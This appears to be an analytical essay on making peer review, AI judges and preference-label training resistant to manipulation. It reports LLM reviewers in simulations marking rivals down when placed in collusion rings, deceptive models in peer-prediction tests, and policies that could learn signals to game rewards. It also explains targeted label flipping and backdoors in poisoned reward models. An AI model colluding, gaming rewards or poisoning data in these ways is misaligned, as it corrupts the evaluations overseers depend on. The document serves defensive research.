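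Using more groups can remove this loss. Suppose everyone writes one paper, reviews three and receives three reviews. In the best unrestricted assignment, each person reviews or is reviewed by at most six others. Seven groups are therefore always enough to separate every reviewer from the people they review, so the organizer can keep that assignment. But each paper then competes only with those in its own group, about a seventh of the total, so its result depends more on which papers happen to be in that group.

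### Blocking exchanges of favors

Partitioning removes the incentive to lie for one's own benefit, while cycle-free assignment tries to stop people from trading favors. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2022) defines a review cycle as a chain in which each person reviews the next person's paper and the last reviews the first's. In a cycle of length two, two people review each other's papers. The organizer chooses a length, and the software has to find an assignment with no cycles of that length or shorter. AAAI 2021 discouraged cycles of length two but did not rule them out.

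Such cycles are common even without collusion. In the data that Boehmer and colleagues used, ordinary assignment software put at least 20% of reviewers and papers in cycles of length two, so a cycle alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Finding a cycle-free assignment is NP-hard, even if the organizer forbids only cycles of length two and each person is qualified to review at most three papers. It is much easier when each paper has many possible reviewers. A simple method adds reviewers one at a time, skipping anyone who would complete a cycle. If it gets stuck, it replaces one earlier assignment with two new ones that create no cycle.

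This works because each paper has few forbidden reviewers. Suppose everyone writes one paper alone and reviews five. A new reviewer of Ana's paper completes a cycle of length two only if Ana is reviewing that person's paper, so forbidding these cycles rules out at most five people. Also forbidding cycles of length three rules out at most 30 people in total, and including length four rules out at most 155. A large conference has far more reviewers than that, although few are experts on any given paper. When Boehmer and colleagues forbade cycles of up to length four, they lost less than 4% of assignment quality with a fast method and less than 1% with a slower one.

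Even so, the rule does little to stop collusion. In the simulation by Xing and Brian, forbidding cycles of length two lowered the success rate of colluding pairs only from 31.2% to 25.7%, because the rule matters only when both partners would otherwise be assigned each other's papers. If each partner succeeds independently 31.2% of the time, this happens in 9.7% of pairs. Canceling one of the two assignments in those pairs would lower the average success rate to 26.3%, close to the simulated result.

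Rings of three, which the rule doesn't cover, succeeded 25.5% of the time without it and 24.9% with it. An organizer could forbid cycles of length three too, but colluders could then form rings of four. They could also do a favor at one conference and return it at the next, which creates no cycle at either.

### Coalitions spread across groups

A coalition can also defeat partitioning. Aziz and colleagues note that Exact Dollar Partition prevents a coalition from gaining by misreporting together (group-strategyproofness) only if all the members are in the same group.

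Suppose each group has one fixed place, and everyone scores the six people in other groups from 0 to 10. Ben and Hugo, who each came second in their groups, could trade scores, with Ben giving Hugo 10 and Gita 0, and Hugo giving Ben 10 and Ana 0.

| Candidate | Average if everyone is honest | Average after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Ben | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Gita | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Hugo | 3.0 | 4.2 |

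Ben and Hugo both win places, although neither could have gained by lying alone.

An organizer who knows about a relationship can put both people in the same group, but strangers who met online may collude without leaving any record that they know each other. If the organizer splits a large pool at random into equal groups, two colluders have about a 50% chance of landing in different groups with two groups and about an 86% chance with seven. Using more groups to preserve expertise therefore makes it easier for colluders to trade favors.

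Hidden loyalties can distort judging even when nobody makes a deal. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies people who most want to win themselves, then want a friend to win, and least want an enemy to win. If the organizer does not know who is friends with whom, no rule can both make honesty everyone's best choice and always pick a deserving candidate when one exists. An organizer who does know can count only reports from people who are neutral toward the candidate, which works if every two candidates have at least one neutral judge in common. The organizer therefore needs the information that declarations of conflicts of interest provide.

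### Do AI judges favor their relatives?

An AI judge may favor answers from its own family of models. *Who Judges Matters* shows that this bias is easy to measure incorrectly. Models from four open families judged each other's answers in 9,312 trials. The obvious measure, how much more often a judge picks its own family than the others, mixes bias with answer quality. By that measure, Qwen's bias was 16 percentage points and Yi had almost none, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

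The corrected measure takes one family's answers and compares how often different judges prefer them.

| Family that wrote the answer | Success rate with its own family's judge | Average success rate with other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

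Rounding explains the small mismatch in the first row. Every model family favored its own answers, and Qwen and Yi did so equally. Adjusting for people's opinions of the same answers did not shrink the bias. The average bias, 6.7 points, was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking. These models are old, so the size of the bias may differ in current ones.

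The evidence that a judge favors its own answers, as opposed to its family's, is weaker than it first appeared. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites one study that attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions, and another that found strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. A developer should therefore compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges before concluding that it is biased.

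Part of the family bias may come from familiarity. In *Who Judges Matters*, words and word fragments were, on average, about twice as predictable to a judge in answers from its own family as in answers from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this does not prove that familiarity caused the bias.

If familiarity matters, a company's name is a poor guide to which models are related. *Preference Leakage* found a much larger bias toward student models trained on the judge's own text than toward those trained on text from a different series in the same family. A model from another company could therefore be more closely related to the judge than one from the same company, if it was trained on the judge's outputs. A conflict-of-interest declaration for a model should list the models that wrote its training data. Where the judge's word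 probabilities are available, a developer can also use them to measure directly how familiar each candidate's answers are to the judge.

### When separating AI judges helps

Family bias matters most when a judge compares answers from different models, as in a public ranking or a preference dataset drawn from several sources. In reinforcement learning, the judge usually compares answers from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for the policy's family would raise all the scores equally and make no difference to training. A preference for familiar text would raise some scores more than others, because some of the policy's answers resemble the judge's own writing more closely. Training could then gradually push the policy toward the judge's style.

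Keeping a judge from scoring its own family's answers removes accidental favoritism, but a company that controls a judge can still use it to mark down competitors. Partitioning would prevent this if the goal were to choose a fixed number of winners, but it does not produce a single fair ranking of all the models. A simpler solution is to have someone with no model in the contest run the judges. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (2025) develops strategyproof rules that use a prediction of who deserves to win, and suggests testing them for combining the outputs of different language models.

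AI judges may also respond to being told that they have allies. Li, Li and colleagues simulated conferences with language models as reviewers, and the prompt explicitly gave them the option of marking rivals down. Models in a ring were told to maximize the ring's acceptances. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash marked outsiders down at 75% of its opportunities when it belonged to a ring and 12% when it did not. When the prompt told ring members to count only their own papers, they still marked outsiders down 39% of the time. The effect was smaller for Qwen3.7-Flash, at 26% for ring members and 15% for others under the same instruction. A judge's prompt should therefore leave out who wrote an answer and whose side the judge is on.

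Keeping judges away from cases in which they have a stake can't remove a bias that all the available judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behavior tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behavior did not. Combining judges from different models did not solve this problem. The judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated more strongly with answer length than people's did (0.87 compared with 0.44).

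Partitioning protects against people who want to win a place, but not against labelers who secretly work for a competitor and want the developer's model to get worse. A false label on almost any item can serve that aim, so moving these labelers to another group would not help. The developer has to exclude them, which requires contracts that forbid working for competitors and a vendor that checks. The developer also has to exclude any AI judge that a competitor operates and could change without notice.

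### When there are few good judges

Excluding one of several equally good AI judges weakens the panel only slightly. If five judges make errors with a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 2.3 independent judges, and dropping one leaves the equivalent of about 2.1. Human specialists are harder to spare. If three of ten qualified doctors have a conflict of interest, the other seven each have to do 43% more work.

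Excluding a judge does much more harm if it is the only good one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy trained with a weak judge received far more undeserved credit than one trained with a better judge. This suggests that replacing a strong, slightly biased judge with a weak, unrelated one could easily make things worse, although the result is not directly comparable with a family bias of about 7 points.

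A developer in that position should probably keep the strong judge and have people, or a capable judge from another family, check a random sample of its verdicts on answers from several families. If the judge and the checkers disagree equally often about every family, the judge may be unreliable but is probably not favoring its own. If the judge gives higher scores than the checkers only to its own family, the developer can estimate the bias and correct for it when comparing models.

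## Combining and rewarding judgments so that lying does not pay

A developer can't always exclude judges who have a stake in the outcome. Labelers with different tastes or political views all care how the finished model behaves, and the developer may want to collect those views. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to combine people's reports, or pay for them, so that nobody has a reason to lie.

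### Why an average rewards exaggeration

Suppose five labelers each say how cautious a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the developer uses the average, 5. The labeler who wants 7 can report 10 instead, which raises the average to 5.6 and brings it closer to her ideal. The labeler who wants 3 has the same reason to report 0.

The median, or middle report, is also 5 when everyone is honest. If the labeler who wants 7 reports 10, the median stays at 5. That labeler can change the median only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from 7.

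Labelers can exaggerate through preference labels without stating a number. A labeler who would honestly choose cautious answers 73% of the time can instead choose them 99% of the time, which raises the score gap her labels imply from about 1 to 4.6.

Labelers can also lie about answers they don't care about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that standard preference learning acts like the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how many rivals each candidate beats on each ballot. Suppose five labelers compare every pair among answers A, B and C. All five rank C last, but three prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none. When labelers compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by total wins, so A gets the highest score. If the two who prefer B falsely say they prefer C to A, A drops to 6 wins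 and B comes first, although three of the five labelers prefer A. If only one of them lied, A and B would tie.

### A limit on every rule

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem extends beyond averages and the Borda count. Their theorem covers any rule that uses people's rankings to pick one outcome without a lottery, when people may hold any ranking. If at least three outcomes can win, either one fixed person always gets their favorite or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

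*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to preference labels. In the paper's model, each of $k$ labelers labels $n$ pairs of answers. Each labeler's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features, with weights specific to that labeler. A labeler can lie by labeling as if their weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across labelers.

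They first showed that one labeler can manipulate two existing methods for learning from several people. Suppose one labeler cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. A method that maximizes total reward picks A, whose total is 1, over B, whose total is 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, her reported reward for A falls to 0 and A's total falls to 0.5. The method then picks B, and her true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler.

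One liar can also do far more damage. In another of their examples, a labeler claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about, herself included. The method then picks an answer that is slightly better for her and nearly worthless to everyone else. The lie works because each honest labeler's preferences are weak. With three or more labelers, a developer could prevent it by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but the lie about warmth doesn't depend on a difference in overall size.

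Kleine Buening and colleagues then proved that any strategyproof method has a worst-case loss of at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

where the best achievable average reward is about 1. With ten labelers, the method can lose 90% of the achievable reward, however many labels it has.

The proof considers a single prompt with many possible answers. Each of the $k$ labelers gets a reward of 1 from their favorite answer, just under 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. By the theorem, a strategyproof method that can produce three or more of the answers must always follow one fixed labeler. Suppose that labeler's favorite gives everyone else almost nothing, while that labeler's second choice is everyone else's favorite. The method then picks an answer with a total reward of about 1, even though another answer has a total of almost $k$. Choosing the labeler at random doesn't help,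 because the labelers might all have different favorites but share a second choice, which would never be picked.

This is a worst case, and the loss would be small if labelers mostly agreed on their favorites. A method has to restrict what labelers can want or what the policy can do to guarantee more.

### The median as a remedy

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method with four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each labeler's data, which gives one list of feature weights per labeler.
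2. Build a confidence set around each list, containing all the weights that the labeler's data plausibly support. More labels make this set smaller.
3. Take the coordinate-wise median, meaning the median of everyone's first weight, then of everyone's second weight, and so on. Repeat this for every combination of weights from the confidence sets, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Rate each policy by its reward under the least favorable median in that set, and choose the policy with the highest rating.

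The last step is pessimistic so that the method does not choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimated weights.

The method avoids the theorem by assuming that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently within a fixed range. The best policy then raises a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and lowers it to its minimum if it is negative. Each feature becomes a majority vote between two options, and the theorem allows strategyproof rules when there are only two. Exaggerating a weight doesn't help because only the sign of the median affects the policy.

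This assumption is hard to satisfy. A model can't be as brief as possible and as detailed as possible in the same answer. When features conflict, the size of each weight matters again, so labelers may gain by exaggerating.

Even under the assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Noise in the labels can give a weak preference the wrong sign, and a labeler can prevent this by exaggerating it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain from lying is at most

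$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $c$ is a constant, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when labeler $i$'s pairs reveal little about some of the possible policies. Halving this limit takes four times as many labels from each person.

The limit on lost reward has two parts. One is proportional to $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of labelers and $n$ is the number of labels each provides. Keeping it constant with ten times as many labelers would take about 100 times as many labels from each. The other part shrinks as labelers are added only if preferences are roughly symmetric, because the argument relies on the median approaching the mean. If 60% of labelers give warmth a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the median is −1 and the mean is +0.6. The method would then minimize warmth however many labelers took part, although maximizing it would produce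 a higher average reward.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove these guarantees but do not train a language model with the method. This would be difficult with an ordinary reward model, whose final layer may use about 4,000 features. Each labeler would have to supply thousands of labels before the developer could estimate a weight for every feature. A short list of features, such as the criteria in a rubric, would be more practical.

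### What a coalition can do to a median

On a single scale, the median is group-strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal point and likes a result less the farther it is from that point in either direction. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) credits this result to the economist Hervé Moulin.

Suppose a coalition wants to raise a median of 5. Members whose ideal is above 5 already report numbers above 5, so reporting higher ones doesn't change the median. The median rises only if someone whose ideal is 5 or lower reports a number above 5. That person prefers 5 to anything higher, so she would lose by taking part. But the argument fails if the other members pay her.

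Group-strategyproofness also doesn't stop people from pushing for an extreme result if that is what they want. Someone whose goal is the most permissive model possible reports 0 and is being honest in the formal sense. A coalition that reports the top of the scale moves the median to a higher position among the honest labelers' answers:

| Coalition's share of all labelers | New position among honest answers |
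|---|---|
| 0% | 50th percentile |
| 10% | 56th percentile |
| 20% | 63rd percentile |
| 40% | 83rd percentile |
| 49% | 98th percentile |

When the result is the median of all reports, a coalition that submits less than half of them can't push it beyond the range of honest answers. This protects well when honest labelers nearly agree, but much less when they are divided. If honest labelers split 60 to 40 on whether a model should be warmer, a coalition making up about a sixth of all labelers can reverse the result. One person with enough fake accounts can do the same, since each account counts as a separate labeler.

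With several features, members can also trade votes. In this example, a positive weight means that the labeler wants more of the feature.

| Labeler | Weight on warmth | Weight on formality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | −4 | −4 |
| Median | −1 | −1 |

The policy can set formality and warmth each to +1 or −1. If everyone is honest, it sets both to −1, and labelers 1 and 2 each get a reward of −2. If labeler 1 instead claims to want more formality and labeler 2 claims to want more warmth, both medians become +1, the policy raises both features, and the two labelers each get +2. Neither could have gained by lying alone. The total reward across all five labelers falls from 4 to −4, entirely at the expense of labeler 5.

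Another strategyproof rule would probably not solve this. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* also notes that the coordinate-wise median is not group-strategyproof when each person wants a result close to their own ideal point in several dimensions. For such preferences in two dimensions, *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) cites a proof that coordinate-wise medians are the only rules that are strategyproof, treat everyone alike and never choose a result that could be changed to help someone without hurting anyone else.

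Successful vote trading does require knowing roughly how the others will vote. The deal above works only because the other three labelers are nearly evenly divided on each feature. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) considers a weaker standard that rules out only obvious lies, meaning those with a better best case or a better worst case than honesty. By its conditions, a coalition with less than half the votes has no obvious lie against the median on a single scale, because it can't block a result that everyone else reports. This might discourage a coalition that has to guess the other labels, but not one that has seen them.

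### Charging people for their influence

A developer could also let people influence the result as much as they like but charge them for it. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each participant pays for the loss their report causes everyone else.

Suppose three groups share a model. One would gain $5,000 if the model were formal, and the others would gain $3,000 and $1,000 if it were casual. The developer chooses a formal model because its total benefit is higher. Without the first group, the developer would have chosen a casual model and the others would have gained $4,000, so the first group pays $4,000. If formality were worth only $3,000 to the first group, it could still win by exaggerating, but it would pay $4,000 and lose $1,000 overall.

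*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) adapts this idea to groups, each of which reports a reward model and how many members it has. It proves that each group then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves a similar result for combining feedback from individual labelers.

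These proofs cover one participant lying at a time, and two participants lying together can easily defeat the basic mechanism. Suppose formality is worth $1,000 to each of two groups and a casual style is worth $4,000 to a third. If the first two groups each claim $10,000, formality wins. It would still have won with only one of these claims, so neither group changed the outcome by itself, and neither pays anything. A single customer with two accounts could do the same.

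Hired labelers expect to be paid, not charged, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Charging for influence seems better suited to a few companies that share a model and know each other's identities.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Developers pay hired labelers and could make that pay depend on the labels. But they can't easily reward correct labels when nobody knows which answer is better. Peer prediction methods instead pay a labeler according to how their labels relate to other people's.

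Paying two labelers whenever they agree doesn't work, because both can get paid by always choosing the first answer. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) analyzed a better rule. It rewards agreement on the same item and subtracts the agreement between labels on different items, because that agreement measures how often the two would agree by chance.

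Suppose two labelers judge six pairs of answers and record which answer in each pair, A or B, is better.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | A | A | B | A | B | B |
| Labeler 2 | A | A | B | A | B | A |

They agree on 5 of the 6 pairs. There are 30 ways to match a label from the first labeler with the second labeler's label on a different pair, and 13 of them agree. The average score is therefore

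$$\frac{5}{6}-\frac{13}{30}=0.4$$

If both labelers always choose A, they agree on every pair and also across different pairs, so they earn $1-1=0$. If only the first always chooses A, she agrees with the second on 4 of 6 pairs and in 20 of the 30 comparisons across pairs. Both rates are two-thirds, so she again earns zero. To keep labelers from treating some pairs differently, the developer chooses at random which labels to compare and doesn't tell them which ones.

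Shnayder and colleagues give an example in which two honest labelers both choose A with probability 0.4, both choose B with probability 0.3, and disagree the rest of the time. They agree 70% of the time on the same item and 50.5% of the time on different items, and their expected score per label is the difference, 0.195. If one labeler reverses all her labels while the other stays honest, her expected score per label falls by 0.39, to −0.195.

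That cost would not stop a determined attacker. Reversing 47 labels can be enough to change a typical preference on a rare subject, and if an honest label earned $1 on average, this would cost about $94. Shnayder and colleagues assume that participants care only about their payment, which excludes someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. Peer prediction can discourage laziness, but a labeler with another reason to lie may accept lower pay.

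Preference labels raise a further problem, because the method assumes that all the items are alike, but some pairs of answers are much easier to compare than others. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, solved this by using three answers to the same prompt. If a labeler prefers A to B, she should expect a third answer, C, to beat B more often than it beats A. One colleague compares C with B and another compares C with A. Writing each verdict as +1 if the first-named answer wins and −1 otherwise, her payment is

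$$s_{AB}\,s_{CB}-s_{AB}\,s_{CA}$$

If she chooses A, and her colleagues say that C beats B but loses to A, she earns $1+1=2$. If all three always choose the first-named answer, she earns nothing. On real data about sushi and music preferences, which didn't fully satisfy the method's assumptions, honesty still earned more than lying. But Chen and colleagues' proof that honesty pays best covers only equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, so it doesn't cover a coalition lying among honest labelers.

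It is unclear how people react to such payments. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) found that participants in an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, answered honestly more often for fixed pay than under peer prediction. But the task took little effort, and the experimenters had not told participants that honesty could pay well. Payments also suit only labelers whom the developer can identify and pay. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that even contracts and performance tests are infeasible for anonymous users.

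### When labelers share a secret signal

Labelers can defeat the multi-item rule by agreeing to judge by a feature that varies from pair to pair but takes no effort to check. Suppose the two labelers in the six-pair example agree to choose the longer answer, which is A in pairs 1, 3 and 5 and B in the others. They agree on all 6 pairs and in 12 of the 30 comparisons across pairs, so each earns $1-0.4=0.6$ instead of 0.4. They earn more than honest labelers, and their labels teach the reward model to favor length.

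A small coalition gains less, because its members often face honest labelers. Take the honest score of 0.195 from above, and suppose the colluders use a signal that is unrelated to quality and picks each answer half the time. A colluder compared with another member earns 0.5, since they always agree on the same item and agree half the time across items. Every comparison between a colluder and an honest labeler earns both of them zero on average. If the developer chooses partners at random, following the signal pays better than honesty only when colluders make up more than

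$$\frac{0.195}{0.195+0.5}\approx 28\%$$

of the workforce. The threshold is lower if honest work takes effort. Random partners therefore make it costly for a small coalition to use the signal all the time, but its members can label honestly on most subjects and lie only on the one they want to change.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers labelers who can either put effort into judging quality or report another shared signal that takes no effort. It proves that if a payment rule uses only the labelers' reports, there are always situations in which everyone would earn more by reporting the effortless signal, unless the rule relies on prior knowledge of how honest opinions are correlated. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) describes rules under which honesty maximizes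 a labeler's pay whatever the others do, but a group may still earn more by changing strategy together. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) concludes that no reward scheme can make labelers honest if they can all collude and pay each other. A scheme can resist collusion if some labelers stay out of the coalition, if members can't use different strategies, or if they can't pay each other. Someone who controls many accounts can vary their strategies and pool their earnings, so resistance then depends on the labelers outside that person's control.

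Gao and colleagues found a simpler remedy, which is to compare some labels with a trusted judge's and pay a fixed amount for the rest. If effort costs $c$ per label and careful work earns $g$ more than careless work when the developer checks it, careful work is worth the effort when the probability of a check is at least $c/g$. With an effort cost of 50 cents and a difference of $5, the developer has to check at least 10% of labels. Adding peer prediction to the checks did not reduce the number needed to make honesty the most rewarding outcome, for any of the peer prediction methods they could analyze. Members of a coalition also can't change the trusted judge's verdict by agreeing among themselves.

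Labelers may share a signal without planning to, because they can all copy answers from the same language model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers had used language models to cheat on a summarizing task. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, they propose that the developer also have a model label the items, then apply the multi-item rule only among items that the model labeled the same way. A worker who copies that model gives every item in such a group the same label and earns nothing.

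A developer who knows about the length signal can counter it by doing the same calculation separately for pairs where A is longer and pairs where B is longer. In the first group, the two colluders always choose A, so they score $1-1=0$. In the second, they always choose B and again score 0. The honest labels in the table would still score about 0.33.

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels with five language models. People's labels agreed with each other in ways that the model's labels didn't explain, as long as the developer used the same model as the cheats. This agreement was enough to penalize workers who copied a model or answered at random, but not to catch every strategy of someone who forms an honest opinion and then alters it, as a deliberate poisoner would. A developer also can't remove the effect of a signal that only the coalition knows.

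### Peer prediction with language models

A similar method can score AI models instead of people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several models answer the same question and used a small separate model, the expert, to measure how informative each answer was. The score of answer $A_s$, compared with another model's answer $A_t$, is

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

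where the probabilities come from the expert. If reading the first answer raises the probability the expert gives the second from 10% to 40%, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The idea is that a well-informed, honest answer helps predict what others will write, including their mistakes.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge.

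In a separate test, peer prediction did better than an AI judge only when the scoring model was very small. The AI judge did better when the scoring model had 1 billion parameters or more, although the largest model being scored had 8 billion. This table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct. Even a useful score tends to have a low correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome.

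| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weaker expert relies more on the answer it has just read, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. Peer prediction may therefore be most useful for models that are much stronger than any trusted judge. Its usefulness also depends on the subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This seriously limits its use for preference labels, which developers need most on subjective questions.

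The theorems do not cover collusion, but Qiu and colleagues ran a first test with four models, some of them told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored better when two models were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. The deceptive models did not coordinate on a shared false answer, so models that did might score better.

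Another method, from *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), rewards models using the determinant of a table that records how often their labels coincide. For Shnayder and colleagues' example, this is

$$0.4\times0.3-0.15\times0.15=0.0975$$

The determinant is zero if either model always gives the same label. In theory, each model does best by answering honestly, though consistently swapping the labels earns just as much. But if two models used a shared arbitrary signal to always agree, choosing A half the time, the determinant would be $0.5\times0.5=0.25$.

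A policy could learn such a signal during training without a secret agreement. If the developer compares several answers from the same policy, training could favor errors that make the answers predict each other well. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of pairs, so their model had little opportunity to find such errors. A long reinforcement learning run would offer many more opportunities. The developer should therefore include answers from unrelated models in the comparison and check some of the results by other means.

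## Training on labels when some are malicious

Payments and voting rules give labelers less reason to lie, but someone who cares more about influencing the finished model than about the pay may lie anyway. The developer then has to train on a dataset in which some labels are false, without knowing which. Several training methods limit the damage, and how well they work depends on how the false labels are distributed across the dataset.

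### Three assumptions about false labels

The mildest assumption is that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and such errors do little harm to a reward model's accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly swapping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The gaps between scores shrank faster, halving when 16% of the labels were wrong for a small reward model and when 33% were wrong for a larger one.

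Under a harsher assumption, an attacker can change a limited share of the data in any way, such as by flipping labels or altering answers. The developer knows an upper limit on that share but not which examples the attacker changed.

The most realistic case is a coalition that chooses which labels to corrupt. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) models an attacker who sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, up to a fixed total. A developer can usually expose a false label by paying another labeler to label the same item, but the learner in this model gets only one label per item.

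An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can damage one of a reward model's abilities and spare the rest. *SAFER* (2025) used a reward model's internal features to find the preference pairs that mattered most for safety, then flipped 0.5% to 5% of the labels. The retrained model judged safety less accurately, but at some poisoning levels it judged ordinary chat about as well as before.

### Correcting for random errors

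If errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, a simple correction removes their average effect. Let $L(w,l)$ be the training loss when the label says that answer $w$ beat answer $l$, and $L(l,w)$ the loss when it says the reverse. Suppose $w$ is the honest choice and each label flips with probability $e$. The aim is a corrected loss, $aL(w,l) + bL(l,w)$, whose average over the flips equals $L(w,l)$. This requires

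$$(1-e)a + eb = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-e)b + ea = 0$$

Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced this loss for direct preference optimization. With 10% of labels flipped, the observed label gets a weight of 1.125 and the opposite label gets −0.125. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. As $e$ approaches 50%, the divisor approaches zero, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

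Suppose 73% of honest labels on a subject favor the better kind of answer. Random flips at a rate of 10% reduce this to 68.4%. If a share $s$ of the observed labels favors the better answer, and the model can fit the subject separately, the corrected loss leads it to predict

$$\frac{s-e}{1-2e} = \frac12 + \frac{s-\frac12}{1-2e}$$

With $s$ at 68.4%, this is 73% again.

The right-hand side also shows why the correction fails against a coalition. The correction moves the prediction further from 50% but never to the other side, so if a coalition has reversed the prediction on a subject, the correction makes the reversal stronger.

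Knowing the true flip rate doesn't help. A coalition can reverse the preference on a subject with 200 labels by flipping 47 of them, which is 0.047% of a dataset of 100,000, so correcting for that rate changes almost nothing. Correcting for the 23.5% rate on the subject itself would still leave the worse answer ahead, because the coalition flipped only labels that favored the better one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary between examples, which is closer to a real attack, but the developer then has to predict where the flips are, and a coalition can put them somewhere unexpected.

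### What corruption-robust guarantees promise

Corruption-robust learning does not assume that errors are random. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) assumes that an attacker has corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs in any way, and gives methods that still provably find a nearly optimal policy.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes an algorithm for several agents acting together. The algorithm estimates the rewards with a method that a limited number of bad examples can't distort much. It then collects all the reward models that remain plausible and looks for a policy that does well under all of them.

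In simplified form, such a guarantee says that the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$c\,\varepsilon + (\text{a term that shrinks as the dataset grows})$$

The constant $c$ depends on how well the data cover the answers a good policy would give. More data does not shrink the first term if the attacker's share stays the same. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* notes that the best possible guarantees in related problems with linear models also grow in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

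The guarantee covers average reward, so it gives little protection to a rare subject. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the subject with 200 labels accounts for 0.2% of prompts. If the policy lost all its reward on that subject, its average would fall by at most 0.002. With 47 flips, $\varepsilon$ is 0.00047, so any guarantee with $c$ above about 4.3 would allow that loss. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary prompts would not lower the average at all. These guarantees are more useful against a general bias.

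### Preparing for the worst on every label

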